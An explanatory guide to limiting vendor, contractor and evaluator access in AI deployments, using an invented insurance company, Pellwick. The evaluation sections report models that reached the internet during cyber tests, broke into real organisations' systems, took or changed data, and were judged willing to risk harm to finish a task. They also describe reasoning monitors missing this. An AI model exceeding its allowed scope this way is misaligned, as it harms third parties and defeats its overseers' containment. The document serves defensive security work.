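If Pellwick replaces a key every T days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the stolen key works for another T/2 days on average. That is about 182 days for a key replaced yearly and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, which is almost 9,000 times shorter.

The yearly figure assumes that nobody notices the theft. If Pellwick notices and revokes the key D days afterwards, where D is less than T, the average exposure is

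D − D²/(2T)

The subtracted term accounts for keys that expire before anyone notices.

| Credential's lifetime | Average exposure if nobody notices | Average exposure if Pellwick revokes it after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 182 days | 29 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 25 days |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Replacing keys quarterly instead of yearly therefore shortens the exposure by 137 days if nobody notices the theft, but by only about four days if Pellwick notices within a month. A company that spots misuse quickly gains little from replacing keys more often, while a one-hour token shortens the exposure whether or not anyone notices the theft.

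Many companies replace their keys less than once a year. Datadog found that 30% of AWS users with permanent keys had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. On Azure, the share with keys that old fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13%.

Short-lived credentials are most useful against thieves who search old logs, backups and agent traces, where a permanent key may still work.

Short-lived tokens are less useful against a thief who steals one while it is valid and acts quickly. In 30 minutes, a thief with a valid token could copy 225 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes and would take about 19 minutes to copy. The token's expiry would prevent the thief from using it again the next day, but the thief would already have the model.

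### When the attacker controls the vendor's system

The 30-minute average applies to a thief who has copied one token. An attacker who controls the host's model-loading service can request a new token whenever the old one expires, and Pellwick's cloud will issue it because the request passes all its checks. Over 20 days, the attacker could get 480 one-hour tokens in a row. The exposure lasts until the host removes the attacker or Pellwick removes the role, as it would with a static key.

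Network restrictions don't help when requests come from the host's own addresses. Some malware is also built to collect short-lived credentials. Datadog describes the Shai-Hulud family, which spreads through software packages and takes these credentials from the service that supplies them to cloud machines. It could keep collecting new ones for as long as it runs on the machine.

The limits on the grant still apply, so the attacker can read only one folder, cannot alter the model, and loses access on 31 March. Pellwick can also shorten the time each role exists. A fine-tuning vendor that runs two six-hour jobs a month needs access for 12 of about 730 hours, and Fireworks AI advised customers to revoke its access to Google storage after each job. An intruder could wait for the next job, but one who had less than two weeks in the vendor's systems might well find no access to use.

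Requiring approval for each session has a similar effect for vendor staff, since the attacker has to persuade someone at Pellwick that there is a reason to log in.

### Keeping development apart from production

A vendor that works in both development and production should have a separate identity in each, so that a credential stolen from one is useless in the other. The other terms of its access should also differ between the two.

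| | Development | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Invented or redacted claims | Live claims, only if the task needs them |
| Permissions | Read and write in the vendor's own area | Read one folder, or call one service |
| Duration | Until the project's end date | One-hour credentials for programs, approval for each session for people |
| Software changes | The vendor can make them | The vendor proposes them and a Pellwick employee approves them |

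Development environments are often less secure than production because engineers need to experiment in them. Engineers grant broad permissions to save time, leave temporary machines running for a year, and copy in real data to reproduce faults. An unusual login that might trigger an alert on a production database usually won't on a test server.

The Fireworks incidents fit this pattern. The second break-in came through Fireworks' development machines, and Cursor stored the exposed traces for historical analysis, separately from live traffic. Both cases come from one chain of attacks, so they can't show how often development is the weak point across the industry.

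Separate accounts don't help if one environment contains credentials for the other. At PocketOS, a coding agent in the test environment found a token that could delete the production database. Pellwick can check for this with the reachable-set search it used on its vendors, starting from every development resource at once. If the search finds a production resource, an intruder in development can reach it.

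Pellwick would fail this check. Its build system runs in the development environment but stores the credentials for the production servers and the claims database, because it installs each new version there. The build system could instead leave each finished version in a folder, and a separate program in the production account would collect it once an employee had approved it. The build system would then need no production credentials. An intruder could still add malicious code to the software, so the employee has to examine the change before approving it.

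Federation can also replace the static keys in a build system. Among organisations that use GitHub Actions, a popular build service, Datadog found that 54% of those on AWS relied entirely on short-lived credentials and another 22% used both short-lived credentials and static keys. On Azure, only 5% relied entirely on short-lived credentials and 52% used both. Organisations that use both may be less protected than they think, because a stolen static key still works until someone deletes it.

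AWS also has a management account, which administers all of a company's other accounts. The same study found that 14% of organisations ran virtual machines in it, up from 9% in 2025. An intruder on one of those machines may be able to take over both development and production, so no vendor should have permissions in the management account.

### Emergency access

During an outage, a vendor may need more access than its normal grant allows. If Pellwick hasn't prepared for this, somebody will share an administrator's password in a chat channel, where it will stay. Pellwick can instead set up an emergency role in advance and leave it switched off.

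Pellwick might create a role that lets its integrator restart the production servers and read their error logs, but not open the claims database. Two Pellwick employees have to approve its use. One of them calls the integrator back on the number in the contract, because an attacker could invent an outage to get the role. The role switches off automatically after two hours, and an extension needs a new approval. Pellwick's security staff get an alert when the role switches on and a record of every command.

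NIST's control AC-12 supports the automatic cut-off by requiring systems to end a session under conditions the organisation sets, such as inactivity, a time of day or a response to an incident. The next morning, someone at Pellwick should read the record, replace any credential that appeared on screen, and check that the role is off.

Pellwick's own administrators also need a credential that works when single sign-on fails, since nobody could otherwise approve the vendor's request. Two employees should control this credential and keep it offline, and no vendor should have a copy. Pellwick should test both arrangements once or twice a year. If the integrator needs the emergency role every week, its normal permissions are too narrow, and Pellwick should add the missing operation to them.

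## Workspaces for outside experts, evaluators and contractors

People are harder to confine than programs, which an access policy can restrict to one folder. A contractor who has to read a medical claim can also photograph it or share their login with a friend. Some outside workers need to use the model before its release, and evaluators often test it with its safeguards off.

### Setting up a contractor's workspace

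Pellwick, the invented insurance-claims company, uses twelve medical coders from a staffing firm. They label past claims and have started rating answers from the unreleased version 8 of the agent.

Pellwick should first establish who the coders are. The staffing firm probably checked their qualifications, but the person who passed the interview may not be the person who does the work. Before the first login, somebody should compare each coder's identity document with their face on a live video call, and Pellwick should ask the firm who does this. Pellwick needs to keep only the date and result of the check, because stored passport scans would be as attractive to thieves as Uber's licence images.

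Each coder then gets an individual account in Pellwick's own sign-on system, so Pellwick can close it without waiting for the vendor. With a shared login, nobody could tell which coder opened a claim, and removing one coder would mean a new password for the other eleven. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, small devices that a user needs in order to log in. A fraudster can talk a coder into reading out a login code from a phone, but can't get a physical device that way.

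The coders work from home on computers that Pellwick cannot inspect. Pellwick could lend them managed laptops, which it can control and wipe remotely. It could also give them remote desktops, which run in Pellwick's cloud and send the coder only a picture of the screen. A remote desktop is usually cheaper for a short project and leaves no claims on the coder's disk. Malware on the home computer can still record the screen and keystrokes, so people who work with very sensitive models should have both a managed laptop and a remote desktop.

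Pellwick should also limit copying by turning off file transfer, printing, USB storage and pasting into outside programs, and by blocking websites the work doesn't require. A coder can still photograph the screen with a phone, but this is slow, whereas a thief who could download the files could take all 5,000 claims in the labelling store in minutes. If the software assigns claims one at a time from a shared queue, each of the twelve coders will see only about 420 of them.

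An outside user's account should open only the models on the project's list. A coder who rates version 8 should be refused access to version 9, even if the coder enters its exact name. The server that runs the models has to check this on every request, because users can still request version 9 when it isn't on a menu.

Session logs should record who logged in, from where, which model they used and which files they opened. Logging the full text of evaluators' sessions is more contentious because it includes the test questions, which the developer could use to train its model to pass the tests. As a compromise, the developer could log accounts, models and numbers of requests, while the evaluator stores the full text under agreed rules and hands over the relevant part after an incident.

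Every account should expire on the project's end date, like any other grant of access. Hurel and colleagues also recommend a termination checklist and a search for dormant evaluation accounts. Someone at Pellwick should then try to log in to a closed account, both through the sign-on system and directly at the labelling tool, which may have a separate password.

### Mythos Preview and the guessed address

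Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders in a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier.

Anthropic has confirmed little of this. It said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The account of how the group got in comes from Bloomberg and partly from the group's own claims. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) summarises it as a contractor's access combined with an educated guess at the model's online address. The group reportedly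 based the guess on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models and on data stolen from Mercor.

Summaries of Bloomberg's report differ on the contractor's role. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview* refers to "compromised contractor credentials", which suggests theft. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a contractor's employee who misused their own access and then let colleagues in. Fortune (2026) reports that a member of the group was a contractor. These outlets all rely on the same Bloomberg story, so a version is not more likely to be true because more of them repeat it.

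The difference matters for prevention because a hardware key or managed laptop can stop a thief who has a contractor's password, but not a contractor who already has the key and laptop and misuses a valid login. But in both versions, a login meant for other work seems to have opened Mythos once somebody entered the right address. If so, checking whether the account was authorized to use that model would have stopped the group.

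A guessable address must never replace such a check. Suppose an address consists of a model's name, a version and a date. Someone who knows the format and can narrow it to 20 names, 10 versions and 30 dates has 6,000 addresses to try, which takes ten minutes at ten a second.

Pellwick should assume that outsiders know every address it has. A long random address would prevent guessing, but it would still turn up in browser histories, logs and chat messages, and anyone who found it could use it. The company also could not shut out one person without changing the address for everybody. Pellwick can test its server by logging in as a coder and requesting version 9 by its exact name. The server should give the same refusal as it does for a model that doesn't exist, or a stranger could use the difference to find out which names are real.

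A list of accounts allowed to use a model also makes misuse easier to notice. According to Tom's Hardware, the group avoided security questions and asked Mythos for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting attention. A filter for dangerous prompts would have missed these requests, but an alert on any request to Mythos from an unlisted account would have caught the first one.

### Tests at Irregular with the internet left on

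Some evaluators run a model in their own environment, so its developer depends on their network settings. Irregular, a firm that tests models' cyber abilities, set exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In several of these exercises, models had internet access that should have been blocked. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November 2026 that the isolation controls "were not configured" and mentioned time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Some models got into real organisations' systems and, in some cases, took or changed data.

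Four laboratories have disclosed incidents from these tests.

| Laboratory | When the tests ran | When the laboratory disclosed them | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September | Four incidents in seven test runs |
| OpenAI | Not published | 4 August | One real website affected |
| Meta | Early July | 5 August | One organisation affected, and a changed database |
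| Google | May | 18 September | Three companies affected |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the partner, and a later Anthropic assessment attributes the fourth incident to the same partner. OpenAI (2026) and Meta also name Irregular. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google's statement mentions only a "testing partner", which the Wall Street Journal identified as Irregular. The table can't give a total number of victims because models from more than one laboratory attacked the same real domain, which happened to match a fictional company name.

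Three other incidents from the same summer had different causes. In the one that affected the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI's models reached the internet from a restricted environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). In another, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had too long a list of permitted sites. In the third, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access.

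Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the fault extended. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and says the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing one scenario would not have fixed the problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, from one unnamed source, that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests, as a company would if the fault extended beyond one scenario.

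Irregular's account is also an incomplete list. The company says it waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented, but its account dates from August, before Google's confirmation and Anthropic's fourth incident, which both came in September.

### Who should have checked the isolation

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic, they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, which neither noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Each company apparently relied on the other, or on the written description of the test.

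The fault was hard to find by reviewing records. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved only six of those runs. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The first review also missed a set of records that included the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude read 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

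The models rarely behaved this way, but the connection was open during every run in a misconfigured environment. A short script that tried to reach an outside website from the test machine would have found it in seconds. Irregular says laboratories typically want results in 48 to 72 hours. That deadline may explain why nobody read the records closely, but it doesn't excuse skipping such a quick test.

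Meta's spokesperson blamed the company's supplier, citing "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) instead questioned Meta's own containment and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Irregular had the first duty to check that the environments were isolated, because it built them and could see how they connected to the internet. But the laboratories had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks, and they should not have handed over a model in that state without proof of isolation. Irregular should have run a connection test before every batch and sent the result to the laboratory. The laboratory should also have run its own test from inside the same machine. Each side should have named a person who could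 refuse to start the batch.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks organisations that run cyber tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices:

- Run each test in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the model, and keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox.
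- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close supervision and with no internet access.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another.
- State which systems the model may touch, and phrase the limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment.
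- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

The partner is still responsible for most of the checking, so Anthropic would benefit from adding its own connection test. The network block is more dependable than any monitor that reads what a model writes. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the records of its incidents, those that review a model's written reasoning after a run missed the most worrying incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors caught this behaviour reliably.

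Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate a model. This is a fair point, and the UK institute allowed access for the same reason. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Monitored internet access was therefore less dangerous in this respect than an unnoticed connection, although the models in the institute's evaluation still acted outside their limits. The institute had listed the networks they could attack but had not explained how they could use the internet.

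### The RUSI taskforce's framework

Hurel and colleagues published their framework for evaluators' access in May 2026, before these disclosures. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

The framework lists seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering with the model, bypassing safety controls, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It also treats weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks. A matrix rates each combination of access type and risk as low, medium or high, where "high" means that the attack would be much harder without that type of access.

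| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Sending queries | Safety bypass |
| Reading the model's internals, such as weights | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the internals, including by fine-tuning | Tampering, safety bypass, weaponisation, lingering access |
| System settings and instructions | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
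| Tools and connections around the model | Lingering access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model is the riskiest kind of access, and that queries and evaluation results carry the lowest risk overall. They also note that stolen credentials and lingering access make the other risks worse, so it is worth removing accounts carefully even when an evaluator can only send queries.

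For each risk, the paper suggests technical, procedural and contractual controls and marks who is responsible. To guard against theft, for instance, the developer would provide an environment that blocks file exports, both sides would review session logs, and the contract would require the evaluator to destroy its data. To guard against stolen credentials, the evaluator would undergo a security assessment before getting access. This is a useful checklist for an auditor, but it has no separate entry for tampering, which the matrix rates as a high risk for anyone who can change the model.

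The framework also fits the Irregular incidents badly. It assigns every technical control to the developer, which makes sense for an account on the developer's systems, but in these incidents the evaluator ran the machines. It covers only risks that people create or amplify, and excludes a model's own misbehaviour. Its matrix treats accidental exposure as not applicable to the tools and connections around a model, which is close to where the fault at Irregular lay. An auditor who uses the framework should therefore add a line for network isolation and name a person responsible for it at each company.

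Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for this kind of access when they wrote, and they describe developers' decisions as ad hoc. They propose that the field agree on common terms for levels of access, develop shared security practices and update the matrix as incidents are reported. Adoption is a further problem because each of these steps depends on voluntary cooperation between competitors.

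### How much access evaluators need

Evaluators have good reasons to ask for more than query access. Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument of Stephen Casper and others that evaluators limited to queries can try only some inputs, choose them based on their own assumptions, and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. They also cite a British government paper that describes evaluators struggling to get the information they need.

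Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents supports this argument. In July, working mainly from what the models had written, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means training a model to act as its developer intends. It changed its mind after using more demanding methods, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Google does not consider its own incidents a case of misalignment, and an outsider who can only query Gemini would have great difficulty checking that.

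The risks of deeper access are just as concrete. An evaluator that holds a copy of the weights has to protect it as well as the developer would. Access to training data could help a competitor rebuild the model. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents, so there is no good estimate of how often evaluators' access leads to theft. But the Irregular incidents caused harm without anyone stealing weights, so a model with its safeguards off needs a sealed environment even if the evaluator can only send it queries.

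Several arrangements give evaluators more than query access without giving them a full copy of the model. A developer can supply the model's complete written reasoning, or allow grey-box access, such as fine-tuning, while keeping the weights on its own machines. Evaluators who need to examine the weights can do so in a remote workspace that doesn't allow file exports, or can send their analysis code to the developer and receive only the results.

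Anthropic's reassessment suggests that evaluators can learn a lot with the full record and a way to rerun the model, without a copy of the weights. One of its main methods was to restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change the evidence it saw and check whether it acted differently. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, which requires deep access, and describes those results as only weakly suggestive. This is one investigation by a developer of its own models, and other questions, such as whether someone has hidden a backdoor in a model, may depend much more on the internals.

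The independent investigation that Anthropic and the evaluator METR have agreed to is another middle option. METR gets records from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also said METR will be able to query the models involved. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

For most evaluations, full records and the ability to rerun the model are a sensible starting point. A developer should give an evaluator access to the weights, inside a workspace that blocks exports, when the evaluator can name a question they can't answer from the records.

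The main objection to these arrangements is that the developer runs the workspace, so it can watch the tests, slow them down or withdraw access when the findings are unwelcome. A contract can fix the length of access and forbid the developer from training on the test questions, but the evaluator would have trouble proving a breach. A government institute could host the workspace instead, so that neither side controls it. The developer would then have to trust the institute's security, which would also need checking, as the UK institute's own incident in July shows.

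## Limiting the data and secrets that vendors hold

A locked workspace keeps data on the customer's own systems, but model hosts, tracing tools and analytics services usually receive copies. An attacker who breaks into one of these vendors can take only what that vendor holds. 杨 reports that Fireworks lost customers' invoices and account balances in October 2026, but no card numbers, because it does not store them.

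OpenAI's loss at Mixpanel was limited in the same way. Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from the company. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites and account IDs. The attacker got no passwords, API keys, prompts or payment details, so OpenAI did not ask anyone to replace a key.

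Mixpanel probably held more data than it needed. A random ID is enough to count how many developers open a page, and adding a name, an email address and an organisation ID helps a fraudster write a convincing message. OpenAI may have had a reason to send names, but it has not given one.

The response was also slow. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November, according to its post *Our response to a recent security incident*, but OpenAI did not receive the stolen dataset until 25 November. In December, OpenAI clarified that the leak also affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had filed help-centre tickets. A customer that records which fields it sends to each vendor, and about whom, can start warning people before the vendor sends it a copy of the stolen data.

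### Six decisions before data leaves

Pellwick sends its tracing vendor the full record of every agent session, including claim text. It should first ask whether these traces need to leave the company. The vendor's main job is to grade the agent's answers, and Pellwick could run the grading program in its own cloud and send only the scores. The vendor would then need neither the traces nor the key to Pellwick's model account. But Pellwick would have to maintain the program, and its engineers would lose the vendor's screens for replaying a bad session. A company with two engineers might reasonably decide not to run its own grading.

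If the traces do leave, the next decision is which fields to include. Grading an answer doesn't require the claimant's name, address or policy number, and often doesn't require the raw output of every tool. But dropping fields doesn't remove sensitive data that people type into the remaining ones. Notion's transcripts at Fireworks had no tool results, but *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion later found third-party API keys in the exposed data.

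The number of records is often the easiest thing to cut. If the agent answers about 90% of claims correctly, a random sample of 10,000 traces is usually enough to estimate that rate to within 0.6 percentage points. Sending millions more would barely improve the estimate. Finding rare faults requires searching more traces, but Pellwick can do that on its own machines and send the vendor only the traces that show a fault.

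Pellwick must also decide how long the vendor keeps each trace. Engineers investigate most faults within a few weeks, so 30 days is a sensible default, enforced by an automatic job. Data for a one-off project can be deleted when the project ends. The data exposed at Fireworks included material that Notion's customers had volunteered for training experiments, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026).

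The fifth decision is whose storage to use. If Pellwick uses its own bucket, it can read the access logs and delete files without asking anyone. The protection is limited because the vendor still needs access, and Cursor lost its traces from a bucket of this kind. In a related case in July 2026, an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the analytics service Metabase and could query some data belonging to Cypress, which makes software-testing tools. Cypress then had to replace the database credentials it had connected to Metabase.

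Some vendors let the customer hold the encryption key for data on the vendor's machines. Fireworks' *Secure Training*, an older guide to fine-tuning, describes this option for datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model). Revoking the key makes the stored files unreadable. But while a job runs, the vendor's software must be able to decrypt the data, so an intruder who controls that software can decrypt it too.

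Lastly, someone has to delete the data and confirm that it is gone. According to the same guide, customers delete their own datasets, while Fireworks deletes checkpoints and job logs after 30 days, or earlier on request. A customer who deleted only the dataset could easily assume that everything was gone. Fireworks also promises "auditable confirmation" of deletion. Pellwick should ask for a confirmation that covers backups, datasets built from the traces, and copies held by the vendor's own suppliers. It should then check that the files no longer open.

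### Masked and synthetic data

Pellwick can sometimes avoid sending real records. When intruders reached synthetic test data that Notion had stored at Fireworks, no customer lost anything.

Invented claims work well for checking that software runs and for training new staff, but they are poor material for expert judgement because their writers include only the difficulties they already know about. Pellwick pays medical coders partly to notice difficulties nobody expected, such as a surgeon's abbreviation that the agent reads as a different operation.

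Masking removes or alters details that could identify a person but keeps the rest of the real claim. Removing names and policy numbers has almost no effect on the coders' work. Removing dates would make many claims unusable, since a coder may need to know whether treatment began before the policy did. Pellwick can instead preserve the intervals by moving every date in a claim by the same random number of days. Ages are harder to mask because replacing an exact age with a five-year band rarely affects coding for adults but can for newborns. Masked claims still need protection, since a rare disease in a small town can identify someone even after careful masking.

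A small trial would measure how much masking reduces label quality. Two coders label the same 200 original claims, and Pellwick counts their disagreements. Then, for another 200 claims, one coder labels the originals and a second labels the masked versions. If the disagreement rate is about the same, masking has done little harm. If it rises sharply, the experts should see the originals in a workspace that blocks copying, and the vendor should receive only their labels.

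### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Many AI vendors offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff cannot review the content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review and legal reporting. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, notes that the term "is not a certification or a standard test". Customers therefore have to read each vendor's terms.

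Live requests are the simplest to cover with a promise of zero data retention, since a vendor can process them in memory and then discard them. The promise usually excludes services that need storage to work. Mistral's *Zero data retention* has an unusually clear list of exclusions, including uploaded files, batch jobs, saved conversations and traces sent to its monitoring tool. Files uploaded through Google's Gemini API remain until the user deletes them or they expire. Fireworks' *Zero data retention* excludes batch jobs and conversations sent through its Responses API. Fireworks stores those conversations for up to 30 days unless the developer turns storage off.

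| What the vendor has | Usual position under zero data retention |
|---|---|
| Live prompts and answers | Covered |
| Conversations saved so that a session can continue | Not covered unless the developer turns saving off |
| Uploaded files and batch jobs | Not covered |
| Fine-tuning datasets and checkpoints | Not covered |
| Traces in the vendor's monitoring tool | Not covered |
| Billing and usage records | Not covered |
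| Keys stored for evaluation jobs | Not covered |

Notion and Fireworks give different accounts of what went wrong with the Notion transcripts. Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from keeping data, and KIberblick quotes its finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, says customers have to remove their own batch files. An optional setting blocks jobs that need storage, but it is off by default and does not erase earlier files.

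Both accounts could be true if Notion ran its classification work as batch jobs, though neither company has confirmed that it did. Fireworks' documentation may have added to the confusion. The May 2026 edition of *Zero Data Retention* applied the policy to every service except the Responses API and did not mention the batch exception. A customer who read it could reasonably have believed that Fireworks kept no data from batch jobs.

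Pellwick can check which of its normal jobs store data by running them in a test account with the blocking setting turned on for an hour. Any job the vendor rejects would have stored data.

Even if a vendor keeps its promise not to retain data, an intruder in its systems can read requests as they arrive. Some retention may also improve safety, because certain kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. OpenAI says some recent deployments of frontier models have required customers to accept retention for this reason. In August it previewed an automated check that works on content held in the customer's own systems, or encrypted with the customer's key, and reports only limited signals to OpenAI.

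### Keys that vendors store on purpose

The May 2026 breach of the evaluation tool Braintrust probably exposed keys that customers had knowingly given it for calling AI models. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May after a report of suspicious behaviour, and emailed customers the next day. It had confirmed harm to only one customer, but told every customer with a stored key to replace it. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that these customers probably included Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe.

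To replace a key, the customer has to enter a new one in the tool and revoke the old one at the AI provider, because deleting it from Braintrust's settings would leave a stolen copy working. Braintrust advised customers to confirm the change by checking the timestamps. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company also planned to show who had changed each key and when. A customer with 40 keys in such a tool needs that record to know which ones still have to be replaced.

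Vendors of this kind remain attractive targets. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine that disclosed incidents in October. Pellwick should therefore store as few keys with its vendors as possible, and none that opens more than one account.

### How secrets get into traces and tickets

Other secrets reach vendors without anyone deciding to send them. An agent may print old secrets from a settings file, or create a new one and display it. *Security Issue* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, describes a user asking an agent to help move credentials out of a file that went to AI providers. The agent generated a new production secret and printed it in the chat, which put it in the stored history. This is one user's report, but it is unsurprising, since the agent had to run a command to make the secret and the trace records the output.

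Programs that save failed requests for debugging can also collect keys, because they may store the whole request, including the header that contains the key. Customers who need help paste logs, settings or the key itself into support tickets, as some of Cursor's users did. Engineers also put keys into the settings of evaluation jobs, as Fireworks' customers did.

Keeping a secret out of these records is much easier than finding it later. Pellwick can route the agent's requests through a small program that adds the key after each request leaves the agent, so the agent never has the key. The logging code can mask known secrets before writing to disk. A support form can reject text that looks like a key, and an evaluation job can request a short-lived credential when it starts.

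### What scanners catch

Secret scanning is meant to find credentials that other safeguards miss. The simplest method looks for known patterns, such as the fixed prefix that many services put at the start of their keys. It causes few false alarms but misses ordinary passwords and any format not on its list.

A randomness test flags strings too jumbled to be words. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is character i's share of the string. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, while one that uses 16 characters equally often scores 4. The test can find unfamiliar keys, but it also flags harmless file fingerprints and misses passwords such as "Summer2026".

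In a live check, the scanner tries the suspected credential on the service that issued it. Success proves that the credential is dangerous, but failure doesn't rule that out, because a key with a network restriction may fail from the scanner's address and work from the vendor's. Testing a customer's credential means using it, so the company should get permission first.

Language models can use context to judge whether a suspicious string is a secret. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes giving a model a 200-character window around each candidate string and asking whether it contains a secret. According to the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), the developers of that newer detector wanted to know whether it could find real credentials without mistaking placeholders and random-looking strings for them.

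A scanner's recall is the share of real credentials it finds, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are real. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues for high recall but warns that investigating false alarms slows developers down.

Scanners can miss most of the credentials in their input. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared scanners on 194 known credentials in web applications. Titus had a precision of 78.4% but a recall of only 20.6%, or about 40 credentials. JSluice found 32.0%, and more than half of its alerts were false. SecretFinder produced 1,402 false alarms. Scanners may well do better on traces, which are mostly plain text, than on web applications, which often contain compressed code that is hard to scan.

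Pellwick can measure the scanner's recall on its own data by planting 100 fake credentials, of the kinds it uses, in a copy of its traces. If the scanner finds 95 of them, its true recall for those kinds is probably between 89% and 98%.

### Why scanning is not enough

Suppose the tracing vendor holds 2,000,000 of Pellwick's traces, and one in 10,000 contains a credential, for a total of 200 credentials. A scanner that catches 95% of them would miss 10, and a thief may need only one. If each of the 10 has a one-in-five chance of still working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A scanner with 99% recall would miss two, which still leaves a 36% chance that at least one works. A scanner with JSluice's recall would miss 136.

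False alarms add to the work. If the scanner wrongly flags one clean trace in 1,000, Pellwick gets about 2,000 false alarms along with the 190 real ones. At two minutes each, reading them all takes 73 hours. Live checks help because reviewers can start with the credentials that still work.

Pellwick has to revoke each credential it finds, since masking the text leaves the credential working and a thief may already have a copy. It should also replace the other secrets the agent could read in the same session, which will include some that the scanner missed. Pellwick cannot revoke its customers' credentials. When Cursor had this problem, it emailed team administrators a list of the keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke them.

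Shorter retention reduces the number of credentials the scanner has to catch. If the 2,000,000 traces arrived evenly over a year, keeping only the last 30 days would leave about 164,000 traces containing 16 credentials, of which the scanner would miss 0.8 on average. If each credential still has a one-in-five chance of working, the chance that the scanner misses at least one working credential falls from 89% to about 15%. Newer credentials are more likely to work, however, and if half of them do, that chance is 34%.

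These calculations assume that the scanner's misses are random, which they often aren't. A scanner without a pattern for Pellwick's internal tokens might miss all of them, in both old and new traces. Pellwick should therefore send fewer traces as well as scan, revoke and delete. A random sample of 10,000 traces would contain about one credential before any scanning.

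## Vendor software and agent tools that run with the company's own permissions

Vendor code on a company's own machines has the permissions of whoever runs it, so sending vendors less data does not protect the company from that code. If an engineer at Pellwick can open the claims database, so can any library inside the program she runs. Nobody has to approve access for the library's author, who may be a volunteer with no contract.

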